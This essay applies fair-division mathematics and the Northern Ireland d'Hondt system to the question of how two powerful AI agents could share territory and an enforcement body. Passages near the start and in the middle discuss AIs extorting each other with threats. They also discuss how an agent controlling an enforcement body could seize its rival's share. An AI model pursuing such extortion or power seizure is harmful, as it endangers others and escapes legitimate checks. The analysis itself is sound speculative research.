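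An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can probably also bind itself to carry out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that using even a small amount of resources to carry out threats could destroy much of the value of the future, because on many views bad things count for more than good things or take fewer resources to produce. In the numerical example, B needs to turn only a third of its share into wilderness to cancel everything A gets from its own land.

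Even threats that nobody carries out can do damage. Agents with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to agents with fewer scruples. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even at considerable sacrifice. They are not sure that a legal system could do this reliably and still be stable and acceptable to everyone, and they admit they haven't studied the subject closely. People have published little about it, partly because learning about threats may make people more likely to use them.

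Dividing resources doesn't by itself prevent threats, even if the division passes the ordinary envy test. An agent with its own share can extort any other agent that cares what happens there.

### Tests that count what others hold

Fairness tests can take the other shares into account. In *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang let each agent value every piece of the resource separately for each possible owner. For example, agent 1 might value a field at 5 if agent 1 owns it and at 2 if agent 2 does. To value a whole division, an agent adds up its values for all the pieces, given who owns each one.

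They then define two tests. A division is *swap envy-free* if no agent would gain by swapping its piece with another agent's, counting the effects of both pieces. It is *swap-stable* if no agent would gain from a swap between any two agents, including two others. With only two agents, the tests are the same.

Brânzei and colleagues show how swap envy-freeness and swap stability differ, using an example in which three agents divide a strip of land. Agent 2 wants only the middle third and agent 3 wants only the eastern third. Agent 1 gets no value from owning land, but benefits if agent 2 has the east and if agent 3 has the middle. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 get the western, middle and eastern thirds respectively. Agents 2 and 3 then have everything they want, and agent 1 gets no value. The division is swap envy-free because no agent can gain by exchanging its own land with another agent. It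 isn't swap-stable, because agent 1 would gain if the other two exchanged their land.

Swap stability does protect agent 1 in cases like this. Brânzei and colleagues prove that if n agents divide the whole resource in a swap-stable way, each gets at least 1/n of the value of its best possible division, which is their version of proportionality. To prove this for two agents, we can add the value of the actual division to agent 1 and the value to agent 1 of the division with the pieces swapped. Each agent holds every piece in exactly one of these two divisions, so if no piece has a negative value, the total is at least the value of agent 1's best division. Swap stability means the actual division is at least as good for agent 1 as the swapped one, so it is worth at least half of the best.

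The condition that nothing has a negative value is essential, and the wilderness example violates it. An equal division of identical land is swap-stable, because exchanging the two halves changes nothing. But the whole territory is worth 100 to A if A owns it and −300 to A if B owns it. An equal division gives A half the sum of these, which is the −100 from before. No division is proportional here, even with a contract. A would need at least 50, half of the 100 it would get from owning everything. That would leave B at most 50 units of gardens, worth 40 to B, which is less than half of what B would get from owning everything.

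Brânzei and colleagues leave negative effects as an open problem and give the example of Coca-Cola losing out when Pepsi gets the best advertising slots. *Externalities in Chore Division* (Sanpui 2023) studies the opposite extreme, in which every piece is a burden to everyone, whoever holds it. In that model, a division is proportional if no agent bears more than 1/n of the burden it would bear under the division that is worst for it. Swap-stable divisions still exist and are still proportional. A's case falls between these two models, because the land is good for A to own and bad for A when a rival holds it.

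### Finding such a division

Two agents can still cut and choose if they compare arrangements instead of pieces. A moves a line across the territory until it values two arrangements equally, one where A takes the west and B the east, and one where they trade sides. Such a line exists under the same conditions as for an ordinary cut. B then picks the arrangement it prefers, and neither agent wants to swap.

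This needs only ordinal judgments, and it works even if A hates what B does with its land. A learns only that swapping the two pieces would be no better. A may still be worse off than if nothing existed.

Brânzei and colleagues also prove that no procedure with a finite number of queries can always find a proportional division, even for two agents. This doesn't contradict the method above, because their model limits the mediator to the two usual kinds of query, each about one stretch of land in one agent's hands.

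The proof uses a case in which each agent values the whole at ⅔ in its own hands and ⅓ in the other's, and the two agents' values are mirror images. One agent's value for any division is the other's value for the same division with the pieces swapped. Each agent's values for a division and its swap add up to 1, so both agents can get half only if the mediator finds a division that is exactly as good as its swap. After any number of questions, only finitely many answers to the next one would let the mediator do so, and an agent's true values may always give a different answer.

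A cutter that can compare whole arrangements doesn't have this problem, because it can look for the balance itself. Brânzei and colleagues show that ordinary proportional procedures work again if agents can say how they would most like a stretch of land assigned and how much they would value that assignment. Their impossibility result concerns exact fairness. A mediator that accepts a small error can cut the land into strips that hardly matter to anyone and get arbitrarily close to the balance. Even with the original queries, it can guarantee each agent at least 1/n² of the value of its best division, which is a quarter for two agents and a hundredth for ten.

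The proof that a swap-stable division exists for three or more agents uses a theorem that Noga Alon published in 1987. Suppose several people each have a numerical measure of the value of land in a strip, and all the measures are continuous. Then there is a way to cut the strip into pieces and sort them into n bundles so that every bundle is worth exactly 1/n of the total by every measure. Brânzei and colleagues apply this to the n² measures that describe how each agent values land in each agent's hands. Each agent then values all the bundles equally in any given agent's hands, so swapping bundles makes no difference to anyone. The division needs at most (n − 1)n² cuts, which is 18 for three agents and 900 for ten. Alon's theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the cuts.

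Agents that can only rank arrangements can still check a finished division. With ten agents, each must consider nine exchanges to test for swap envy-freeness, or 45 to test for swap stability. If an agent has gaps in its preferences, a division can still pass the weak form of these tests. But the existence proof doesn't apply to agents that can only rank, because "exactly 1/n of the value" has no meaning for them, and the Simmons–Su method can't handle preferences about who gets the other pieces.

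### Whether objections should count

So far A's hatred of wilderness has counted like any other preference. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that preferences about other people's lives should not count in this way. According to BLTC Research's website about utilitarianism, he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what someone else does or gets. A government that adds up everyone's preferences should count my wish to be rich and yours. If it also counted my wish that you be poor, I would influence your share as well as my own, which Dworkin called double counting.

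Chang gives a stronger reason for ignoring some external preferences. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. A utilitarian adding up everyone's satisfaction and suffering might conclude that the majority should remove the minority. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, replied that nobody's prejudice is strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that the prejudice doesn't have to be very strong, since a large enough majority can outweigh any number of victims. He would leave malicious and racist preferences out of the sum.

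A merged agent has the same problem, because it maximizes a sum. Suppose it gives A's and B's goals equal weight, B gains 1.2 from each unit of wilderness, and A gains 1 from each unit put to its own use. If A doesn't mind wilderness, the merged agent covers the whole territory with it, since 1.2 is more than 1. But if A loses 3 from each unit of wilderness, the sum for wilderness drops to −1.8 per unit, and the merged agent devotes the whole territory to A's use. An agent that expects to merge therefore has a reason to cultivate its hatreds.

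Division gives A no such advantage. A's objection doesn't entitle it to any of B's land, and A can change what B does only by offering something in return. In that sense, external preferences already play no part in setting the shares.

The agents could go further and agree never to make or enforce deals about what happens in each other's shares. They wouldn't need inspectors, and B would have less reason to adopt bad habits. Dworkin (1981), writing about pornography, describes a similar "goal-based" argument for tolerance: even if a practice is bad for the community, trying to suppress it may do more harm in the long run. But in the numerical example, tolerance would leave A with −100, when both agents would gladly sign an agreement that gives A 30 and B 56. Tolerance also wouldn't stop an extortionist that can bind itself without anyone's help.

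The argument for ignoring external preferences is much weaker when there are victims. Nobody gets hurt if Lewd reads a novel, but the animals on B's land do, if A is right about them. Their wish not to suffer is a personal preference in Dworkin's sense, and it has no influence on the division only because animals don't own land or sign treaties. If the agents also ignore A's objection, they ignore the only party that speaks for the animals. John Stuart Mill's principle, which Holbo quotes in defence of letting people make foolish deals, permits interference to prevent harm to others, who may include those living on a neighbour's land.

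The treaty could therefore forbid certain kinds of cruelty in every share, just as owning a house doesn't entitle anyone to imprison people in it. This would protect the victims without requiring A to bargain for their safety one unit of land at a time. But the agents would have to agree on who counts as a victim. If B thinks that wild animals live good lives, or that simulated animals feel nothing, it will see the rule as only A's preference and ask for compensation before signing.

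Where no such rule exists, payment may still help. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a minority who care about digital minds could persuade an indifferent majority to treat those minds much better, if better treatment is cheap. If it is expensive, the minority may not own enough to pay for it. When gardens were worth only 0.4 to B, B would have kept part of its land wild even if A had handed over every unit it had.

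## An institution that only one agent can control

Both the division and a treaty that forbids cruelty in every share need to be enforced. Suppose A and B set up an enforcement body with inspectors, judges and weapons, strong enough to stop either of them from taking the other's land. They can't divide this body the way they divide land. If each controlled half of the weapons, they would have two rival armies, as they did before the treaty. But if A controls the whole body, A can have the judges rule that B broke the treaty and then take B's share.

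If two agents both want control of the institution, no allocation of it is envy-free, because the agent without control prefers the other's position. Land or energy can make up for this only if that agent values some amount of them as much as control. The agents could abolish the institution, which would remove the envy but leave both without any protection.

Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026) contrasts two biblical stories. Abraham and Lot could divide the land of Canaan by having one cut and the other choose. King Solomon had to decide between two women who claimed the same baby, so he asked which of them deserved it more. Two AIs have no judge like Solomon, and if they could build one that both trusted, they would already have solved most of their problem.

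### Envy-free up to one item

When goods are indivisible, researchers usually allow a little envy. A division is *envy-free up to one item* (EF1) if, whenever one agent envies another, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. The removal is hypothetical, so the other agent keeps the item.

A division that gives A total control of the body passes this test, because without the body A would have nothing for B to envy. If the agents also have ten identical power stations, A can take the body and five stations, leaving B the other five. This is still EF1, even if B values the body more than all ten stations. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) calls EF1 fairly weak because the item it ignores may be a house or an expensive car. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2020) doubts that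 a person dividing three houses with a sibling would settle for one house because the division is EF1.

A stricter test, *envy-free up to any item* or EFX, requires the envy to disappear whichever item is removed. If A had the body and one power station, the division would fail this test, because B would still envy A for the body after the station was removed. So if both agents value the body above everything else and A controls it, B must get all ten stations. B is better off under this division, but A still has total control of the body.

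EF1 works better when no single item matters so much. It is easy to achieve if values are additive, because the agents can just take turns picking their favourite remaining item. An agent that picks earlier never envies one that picks later. The later agent's envy disappears if we ignore the earlier agent's first pick, because from then on the later agent picks first in every round.

Another method needs only comparisons between bundles. A mediator hands out the items one at a time, always to an agent that nobody envies. If every agent is envied, some of them must form a circle in which each prefers the next one's bundle, so the mediator gives each agent in the circle the bundle it prefers. Any new envy comes from the last item added to a bundle, and removing that item would end it. Even if agents' preferences have gaps, the method produces an EF1 division in the weak sense, provided that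 their strict preferences are transitive and they prefer more to less. If their preferences are cyclic, the mediator might pass bundles around forever.

With additive values, an EF1 division that is also efficient always exists. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) shows that this can fail, even for two agents, when extra items add less and less value. In its eight-item example, EF1 requires that each agent get four items, but for every such split there is an uneven one that both agents prefer.

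An EFX division does not always exist. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) used a program that solves logic problems to find a case with three agents and eight items where no division is EFX. With three agents and at most seven items, an EFX division always exists. Their counterexample also relies on diminishing value. For additive values, EFX divisions exist for up to three agents, and the question for four or more was still open in October, according to *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026).

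### Lotteries and turns

The agents could toss a coin for the body. Each would then only have to judge whether an even chance of getting it is better than no deal. But the winner would have total control, and if it would use the body to take everything, the toss is a lottery for all the agents' resources. An agent with diminishing returns to resources prefers a guaranteed half to such a lottery, so it would lose much of what it gained by agreeing to divide.

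The agents can also take turns controlling the institution. One agent can split the terms in office into two sets that it likes equally, and the other can choose between them. This needs only ordinal judgments. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi mention people who own a house together and live in it at different times, but they note that managing shared property is inconvenient.

Taking turns is riskier with an enforcement body than with a house, because the agent in control can use the body to stay in control. Suppose an agent would need 30 days to prepare to seize the other's share. Terms must then be shorter than 30 days, and each handover must undo whatever the last agent prepared. A longer second term doesn't compensate the agent that goes second, because it may never get its turn. Each agent may behave well if it expects the other to be in charge next, but only while it intends to hand over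 control.

### Whether indivisible goods cause wars

Political scientists have asked whether indivisible goods like this explain why rational states fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought they were rarely the real cause. Most disputes involve several issues, so a state that gives way on one can get money or a concession on another. A lecture outline by Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists shared control and side payments under the same heading.

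Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisibilities "should really be seen as commitment problems". To see why, suppose A would win a war for the body with probability 60%, and the war would destroy a sixth of everything. If the agents instead hold a lottery with 60:40 odds, each has the same chance of winning, and the winner gets everything undamaged. Both should therefore prefer the lottery, and neither needs a numerical scale to see this.

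So a peaceful deal exists even though nobody can divide the enforcement body. If the agents agree on the odds and fight anyway, they must expect the loser of a coin toss to reject the result. Powell's diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't help A and B much, because the body that would normally make the loser accept the result is the one nobody controls yet. Agents that could bind themselves to accept a coin toss could probably also bind themselves to respect each other's land, so they would have less need of an enforcement body. Agents that can't make such commitments need the body more, and will also find it harder to decide who controls it.

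### Paying the agent that goes without

Money or energy can be divided even when control can't. Su's theorem about housemates uses this fact. The housemates can't divide the rooms, but they can divide the rent. Su proved that n people renting n rooms can always split a fixed total rent so that each prefers a different room, if three conditions hold:

- **Good House:** however they split the rent, each person finds some room acceptable.
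- **Miserly Tenants:** each person always prefers a free room to one that costs something.
- **Closed Preference Sets:** a person's preference for a room carries over to the limit of a sequence of prices, as it did for cuts of land.

The proof is much like the one for land and again relies on Sperner's lemma.

Suppose the body needs 100 units of energy a year to run, and the two "rooms" are controlling it and going without. The mediator proposes how to split the 100 units between the rooms and asks each agent which room it would take. If the agent in control would supply nothing, both choose control. If it would supply all 100 units, miserly agents choose to go without. Each agent switches somewhere in between. If A switches when control requires 70 units and B when it requires 40, both are satisfied when A takes control and supplies 55 units while B goes without and supplies 45. Neither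 envies the other, and neither has said how much it values anything.

An agent that would not give up control at any price violates the Miserly Tenants condition, because it takes control even when control costs 100 and going without is free. It also violates Su's weaker condition, that nobody chooses the most expensive room when another is free. If only one agent is like this, there is still a solution, in which that agent takes control and pays the whole 100. If both agents are like this, no split of the rent works.

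The agents could raise the payment above the cost of running the body. In another version of the theorem, everyone pays a fixed amount into a pool, and whatever remains after rent is returned as rebates attached to the rooms. This allows negative rents, so A might pay 150 for control while B receives 50 for going without. This version doesn't require the Miserly Tenants condition, but it assumes that people refuse any room that comes with no rebate. Su doubts that negative rents are realistic, because the people who pay would be more likely to "ditch the subsidized housemate" and keep both the room and the money.

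This worry is serious with an enforcement body, because A could use the body to take back the 50 units, along with B's land. B may therefore refuse every price because it can't rely on keeping the payment, even if it isn't fanatical about control. Compensation works better if the body has limited powers, or if A pays with something it can't take back, such as energy that B uses up at once.

An agent that can't compare control with energy differs from one that won't give up control for any amount of energy. The first agent doesn't prefer the other share, so the mediator can easily find a weakly envy-free deal for it. But if it can't compare control with payments from 5 to 90 units of energy, it might give up control for 5.

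### Splitting up the functions

The agents might avoid giving either of them total control by dividing the body's functions, as parties in Northern Ireland divide government ministries. Suppose there are four functions: inspectors, judges, weapons and the budget. Two agents can share out such a list by the *undercut procedure*, which Brams, Kilgour and Klamler published in 2012. Aziz (2013), in *A note on the undercut procedure*, gives a simpler version:

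1. Each agent lists its *minimal bundles*. A bundle is minimal if the agent likes it at least as much as all the remaining items together, but would prefer the remaining items if the bundle lost anything.
2. If the lists differ, one agent proposes to take a minimal bundle that is not on the other's list.
3. The other agent either accepts the remaining items or undercuts the proposal. To undercut, it takes a smaller part of the proposed bundle and leaves the proposer everything else.

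Suppose A values the weapons and any one other function more than the remaining two, but values the other three functions together more than the weapons alone. B cares little about the budget and values any two of the inspectors, judges and weapons more than whatever is left. A proposes to take the inspectors, the judges and the budget. B would get only the weapons, so it undercuts A by taking just the inspectors and the judges. A then gets the weapons and the budget, and each agent prefers its own bundle to the other's.

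The procedure works because a minimal bundle is only just good enough for A, the proposer. If B takes only part of it, A prefers what B leaves. B can find a part that is good enough because the bundle isn't minimal for B.

Aziz proves that two agents with different lists can always find an envy-free split. If the lists are the same, an envy-free split exists only if both agents like its two parts equally. For example, if A and B both think weapons outweigh everything else, the only minimal bundle on either list is the weapons, and the agents are deadlocked. Splitting up the body therefore helps only if no single function is decisive. Weapons may well be decisive, because an agent that controls them can ignore the judges.

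The agents could design weapons that work only with an order from the judges. If A controlled the weapons and B controlled the judges, each could stop the institution from acting, but neither could use it alone. The two functions would then be worth more together than apart. Aziz's version allows this, but the original assumed that replacing an item with a better one always improves a bundle. In Aziz's example, a divorcing husband prefers either of two dogs to the car, but prefers a dog and the car to both dogs. The original version also started by letting the agents claim their favourite items, and Aziz shows that this step can make them miss an envy-free split.

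The undercut procedure needs only rankings, but Aziz assumes that they are complete and transitive. It can still work with incomplete rankings if each agent counts a bundle as good enough whenever it doesn't prefer the remaining items. If A proposes a bundle and B prefers it to the remainder, B can still find a smaller part of that bundle that is good enough, and A will prefer what B leaves. The resulting split is envy-free in the weak sense that neither agent prefers the other's share, so an agent that can compare very little may again end up with very little.

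The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of functions. There are 8 ways to split 4 functions into two bundles, but 524,288 ways to split 20. If the agents have unequal claims, such as 60:40, they also need numerical values, because the agent with the larger claim has to judge whether its bundle is worth one and a half times the other's, and the agent with the smaller claim has to judge whether its bundle is worth two thirds as much as the other's.

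### How many institutions to share

Two agents dividing many institutions need to share at most one of them. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi explain that n agents with additive values can always find an envy-free and efficient division of goods with at most n − 1 sharings, where a good owned by two agents counts as one sharing. For two agents, A and B, we can order the institutions by how much A values each one relative to how much B does. A takes institutions from one end of the list, B takes them from the other, and they share at most the one where they meet.

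This limits how many institutions they share, but they may not be able to choose which. Suppose A values the enforcement body at 60, the power grid at 30 and an archive at 10, and B values them at 60, 10 and 30. Neither agent can have the whole enforcement body, because the other would get at most 40 out of 100. So A takes the grid, B takes the archive, and each gets at least a third of the enforcement body, even though it is the hardest of the three to share.

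Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi tested their method on real cases from Spliddit, a fair-division website, and found that more than half could be settled with fewer than the maximum of n − 1 sharings. However, the method needs numerical values that can be added up, and it assumes that a third of an institution is worth a third of the whole. That assumption is reasonable for a shop's profits, but a third of the votes in an enforcement body may be worth nothing if the other agent has the rest.

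### When everyone cares who is in control

So far, we have assumed that an agent who doesn't control the institution only misses out on a benefit. In practice, B is also in danger if A controls it, and a third agent may care a lot about which of them does. Like the swap tests for land, the fairness tests therefore have to account for externalities by checking whether an agent would gain by exchanging bundles with another.

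*Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) proves that two agents can always find a division that is EFX in this sense, and therefore EF1. The proof assumes that each agent can assign a value to every item in each agent's hands and add these values up. One agent works out how much better it is to have each item than to let the other have it. Starting with the items where this matters most, it makes two bundles that are as even as possible. The other agent then chooses a bundle. If the enforcement body is the only item, the chooser takes it and has total control.

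With three agents, EFX can fail. In an example from the same paper, agents 2 and 3 are rivals and agent 1 is neutral. Each agent values each of six ordinary items slightly more when it owns the item than when another agent does. A seventh item is much like an enforcement body. Each rival values this item at 24 if that rival gets it, 16 if the neutral agent does, and 0 if the other rival does. The neutral agent hardly cares about it.

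If one rival gets the special item, the other accepts this only if the owner gets far fewer ordinary items, or none. But then at least one agent has so few ordinary items that it envies another agent with more. If the neutral agent gets the special item, it has to take fewer ordinary items than either rival, and it will envy them because the special item is worth so little to it. There is still an EF1 division, in which the neutral agent takes the special item and every agent takes two ordinary ones. Both rivals much prefer this to control by the other, which is a good argument for giving an enforcement body to a neutral party, if there is one and it will stay neutral.

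In general, even EF1 can fail. In *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026) study how many items the test must set aside when one agent compares its bundle with another's. They prove that a number that grows as the square root of the number of agents is always enough and, in the worst case, necessary, so four times as many agents may need twice as many items set aside. The result holds even if every value is 0 or 1 and each agent always likes having an item at least as much as letting another agent have it. If values aren't limited to 0 and 1, it holds even if agents are affected only by what one particular agent gets, much as everyone might worry about the agent with the weapons.

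To prove that so many items are necessary, Connor and colleagues start with a large collection of items and many overlapping sets of them. They give pairs of agents opposite interests in each set. If the agents needed to set aside only a few items, agent 1's bundle would have to contain almost exactly 1/n of every set. But mathematicians already knew how to choose the sets so that any bundle deviates from this share in at least one set, by an amount that grows as the square root of n.

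We can't yet conclude much about a handful of AIs from this result. An EF1 division always exists for two agents. One also exists for three if all values are 0 or 1 and each agent likes having an item at least as much as letting another have it. The explicit bound in the proof exceeds one item only with more than about 18,000 agents, and Connor and colleagues leave finding a small counterexample as an open problem. For a few agents, the more immediate problem is that an EF1 division can still give one of them total control.

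### Whether joint control is merging on a smaller scale

The remaining option is for A and B to control the body together. In the simplest arrangement, it acts only when both consent. Each agent only has to compare a proposed action with doing nothing, so neither has to say how strong its preferences are. But an agent that breaks the treaty will refuse to consent to its own punishment. The agents could instead have the body punish violations automatically unless both agree to stop it. Then an agent that gains from a punishment triggered by a false alarm can refuse to stop it. To avoid both problems, the agents need a body that can decide for itself what the treaty requires.

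Such a body looks a lot like the third AI that Dai suggested two AIs could build to replace them. The agents have to agree on how it will decide cases the treaty doesn't cover. If they tell it to weigh A's interests against B's, it needs cardinal utilities and a weight, as a merged agent does. It also needs beliefs about what is happening in each share, and in Dai's example of the safe, different beliefs were enough to keep the two AIs from merging. The body also has to be stronger than either agent, so they could lose everything if they make a mistake in its design, just as in a full merger.

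However, the body has much less to decide than a merged agent. It can check that A's machines stay off B's land without knowing whether a reef is worth more than a library. The agents can write many of the rules in terms of borders and physical amounts. They can also agree to change a rule only when both prefer the new one. If an agent with gaps in its preferences couldn't decide, the old rule would stay, which does little harm if that rule is tolerable.

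Joint control also replaces one enormous decision with many small ones, which suit lotteries better because neither agent has to bet everything on one toss. If the body tosses a coin to settle each of 1,000 equally important disputes, each agent will almost certainly win between 450 and 550 of them. This works only if winning one dispute doesn't let an agent decide the rest, so the agents would have to exclude questions such as who commands the weapons from the coin tosses.

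How close joint control comes to merging goals depends mainly on what the agents care about. If their values are separable, so that each cares only about its own land, the institution they jointly control has to do little more than guard the borders, and they could probably agree on that without merging any goals. But if A cares about the animals on B's land, the institution has to decide what counts as suffering and how much of it to allow, so A and B would have to agree on the issue where their values differ most.

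## Sharing out government ministries in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's nationalist parties want it to join the Republic of Ireland, and its unionist parties want it to stay in the United Kingdom. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended thirty years of violence, gave both sides a place in one government, the Executive. The parties divide its departments between them without first agreeing on a programme. The Executive that took office in February 2024 didn't settle on one until about a year later.

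### Picking ministries in turn

The parties pick ministries in turn, in an order set by the *d'Hondt rule*, which the Belgian lawyer Victor d'Hondt devised in the nineteenth century for sharing out seats in parliament. Before each pick, every party gets a score:

S / (1 + M)

S is the number of seats the party held when the Assembly, Northern Ireland's parliament, first met after the election, and M is the number of ministries it already holds. The party with the highest score chooses any ministry that is still free, which lowers its score for the next round. If a party refuses its turn, the party with the next highest score gets the turn instead, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Understanding the D'Hondt Method*.

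In the election of May 2022, Sinn Féin, a nationalist party, won 27 of the 90 seats. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) won 25, Alliance, which is neither nationalist nor unionist, won 17, the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) won 9 and the nationalist SDLP won 8. When an Executive formed on 3 February 2024, the Assembly first elected a justice minister from Alliance in a separate vote. That post counts as a ministry, so Alliance started with a score of 17/2 = 8.5. The parties then made seven picks, which the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) record in order.

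| Round | Sinn Féin | DUP | Alliance | UUP | SDLP | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 25 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin: Economy |
| 2 | 13.5 | 25 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | DUP: Education |
| 3 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | Sinn Féin: Finance |
| 4 | 9 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | DUP: Communities |
| 5 | 9 | 8.33 | 8.5 | 9 | 8 | UUP: Health |
| 6 | 9 | 8.33 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 8 | Sinn Féin: Infrastructure |
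| 7 | 6.75 | 8.33 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 8 | Alliance: Agriculture, Environment and Rural Affairs |

Sinn Féin and the UUP tied in round 5. *Part III Executive Authorities* (2016), in the Northern Ireland Act 1998, breaks ties by repeating the calculation with first-preference votes instead of seats. Sinn Féin had 250,388 votes and already held two ministries, so its score was 250,388/3, or about 83,463. The UUP held none, so its score was its full 96,390 votes, and it picked next.

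Counting Justice didn't change how many ministries each party got, but it moved Alliance's pick from third to last. The SDLP never had the highest score and went into opposition. A party can later change its ministers without a new round of picks. For example, John O'Dowd, who took Infrastructure for Sinn Féin in 2024, was finance minister by November 2026, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 21/11/26* (2026).

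On its turn, a party only has to name its favourite among the ministries left. Gaps in its preferences don't prevent this, but a cycle in them could, as in the Simmons–Su method.

The rule can also handle unequal claims without putting a value on any ministry. If two agents with claims of 60 and 40 divide five institutions, the first agent picks first and gets three picks, while the second gets two. But those three picks aren't necessarily worth 60% of the total. If one institution matters more than the other four together, the first agent can take it with its first pick.

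### Picking out of order

A party can sometimes get better ministries by not picking its favourite first. Suppose parties A and B take turns to pick from four ministries, and A goes first. A ranks them Finance, Education, Health, Transport, and B ranks them Education, Health, Transport, Finance. If both always pick their favourite of the ministries left, A gets Finance and Health. But because B ranks Finance last, A can take Education first. B then takes Health, and A takes Finance on its second turn, which gives A its top two choices.

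The Northern Ireland case prompted Brams and Kaplan (2004), in *Dividing the indivisible*, to study what happens when parties know each other's preferences and plan ahead like this. With two parties, the result is still efficient in terms of their rankings, according to Brams's summary in *Analysis and Design of Electoral Systems* (2004). With three or more, planning ahead can leave every party worse off, a problem that researchers first found in professional sports drafts. Suppose three parties pick in the order A, B, C, A, B, C, with these rankings:

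| Party | Ministries from best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | Finance, Education, Health, Transport, Housing, Farming |
| B | Housing, Farming, Education, Finance, Transport, Health |
| C | Health, Farming, Housing, Transport, Finance, Education |

If everyone picks honestly, A gets Finance and Education, B gets Housing and Farming, and C gets Health and Transport. But if A starts with Finance and the others plan ahead, B takes Education, since Housing can wait. C then takes Health, and the best ministry left for A is Transport. To avoid this, A takes Health first. Then B takes Housing, C takes Farming, A takes Finance, B takes Education and C gets Transport. Compared with honest picking, A has Health instead of Education, B has Education instead of Farming, and C has Farming instead of Health, so all three are worse off.

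A three-way swap would repair the damage, but the parties in Northern Ireland couldn't trade ministries after picking them (O'Leary, Grofman and Elklit, 2005, *Divisor Methods for Sequential Portfolio Allocation in Multi-Party Executive Bodies*). Brams and Kaplan designed a procedure that combines picking with trading, under which two parties do best by choosing honestly, but they had difficulty extending it to three or more. They also found that picking earlier can hurt a party.

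O'Leary and colleagues doubt that real parties know enough about each other for this analysis to apply directly. When four parties picked ten ministries in 1999, they let rivals take some that they later regretted losing. The DUP complained that nationalists controlled both education ministries, although it could have taken either one itself.

### Caring who gets the rest

The 1999 picks also suggest that the parties' values were not separable. Unionists boycotted a first attempt in July, and Sinn Féin took Agriculture before Education. When unionists took part in November, Sinn Féin took Education first and left Agriculture. This looks like an inconsistency, but O’Leary and colleagues think Sinn Féin cared who would get Education if it didn't. In July that would have been the SDLP, a fellow nationalist party, and in November it could have been a unionist one. (They also mention that Sinn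 Féin may have hidden its real preference in July.)

The UUP chose Culture over Health or Agriculture, which both had large budgets. O'Leary and colleagues believe it did this to stop nationalists from controlling policy on parades, public symbols and language.

They also see the breaks that parties requested during the picking as a sign that values weren't separable, since a party with a fixed ranking would have nothing to reconsider. This evidence is weaker, because a party that plans ahead also has to think again when a rival surprises it. In 2024, the DUP took Education, though Gould (2024) reports in *Stormont* that people had expected it to choose Finance. Sinn Féin then asked for a break and took Finance twelve minutes later.

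So, like the agent that hated its neighbour's wilderness, a party may have to judge whole arrangements, including the ministries its rivals will hold.

### What the parties still have to share

The d'Hondt rule leaves several important things undivided:

- **The joint office at the top.** Sinn Féin, as the largest party, nominates the First Minister, and the DUP, as the largest unionist party, nominates the deputy First Minister. The two have equal powers, and if either resigns, the other also loses office.
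- **Justice.** The minister needs the support of a majority of nationalists and a majority of unionists in the Assembly. Alliance has held the post for most of the time since 2010, so control of the courts and police policy has usually gone to a party outside the two rival camps.
- **The budget.** The departments draw on the same money, and the Executive has to agree how to split it.
- **Decisions that cross departments.** These go to the whole Executive, where any three ministers can insist on a vote that needs support from both sides.

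The parties also have to agree on how many ministries there are. In 1998, they already knew the election results, so they could work out who would benefit from each number. Unionists and nationalists would have held the same number of ministries if there were six or ten, but unionists would have held a majority if there were seven, eight or nine. The SDLP could veto the choice, and the parties settled on ten.

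### Two collapses

In January 2017, Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin resigned as deputy First Minister, which also removed the DUP's First Minister, Arlene Foster, from office. The immediate dispute was about a green heating subsidy that Foster had introduced as enterprise minister. It paid businesses more than they spent on fuel, so they could profit by burning more, and officials feared it would cost Northern Ireland hundreds of millions of pounds. McGuinness wanted Foster to step aside during an inquiry, and she refused.

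Sinn Féin then declined to nominate a replacement, and talks stalled over its demand for a law to protect the Irish language. Civil servants ran the departments for three years. In January 2020, after both parties had lost votes in a UK general election and nurses had gone on strike, the British and Irish governments published a compromise that included language laws and promised extra money. Both parties accepted it.

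In February 2022, the DUP's Paul Givan resigned as First Minister over the part of the Brexit agreement that required checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. After the election in May, the DUP refused to nominate a deputy First Minister. The other ministers stayed on until October and could run their own departments, but they couldn't pass a budget or take decisions that needed the whole Executive.

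The UK Parliament kept extending the legal deadline for forming an Executive, the last time to 8 February 2024 (*2024 Northern Ireland Executive formation*). The DUP returned after the UK government agreed to reduce the checks. The government had also offered £3.3 billion for public services if the Executive came back.

### What caused them

Neither collapse began as a dispute over who should hold which ministry. The heating subsidy was one department's mistake, but it threatened a budget that all the departments shared. Ministers also upset each other's voters. A few weeks before McGuinness resigned, a DUP minister cut a £50,000 bursary scheme for people learning Irish, which saved his department very little and angered many nationalists. The 2022 dispute was over the Brexit agreement, which only the UK government and the EU could change.

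The joint office allowed these disputes to bring down the whole government, because a party can stop everyone from governing by refusing its half of the office. A party that refuses a ministry mostly hurts itself, since another party takes that ministry. When unionists boycotted the picking in July 1999, the SDLP got six ministries and Sinn Féin got four. The UK government had expected this and had issued an order that cancelled any result without at least three ministers from each side.

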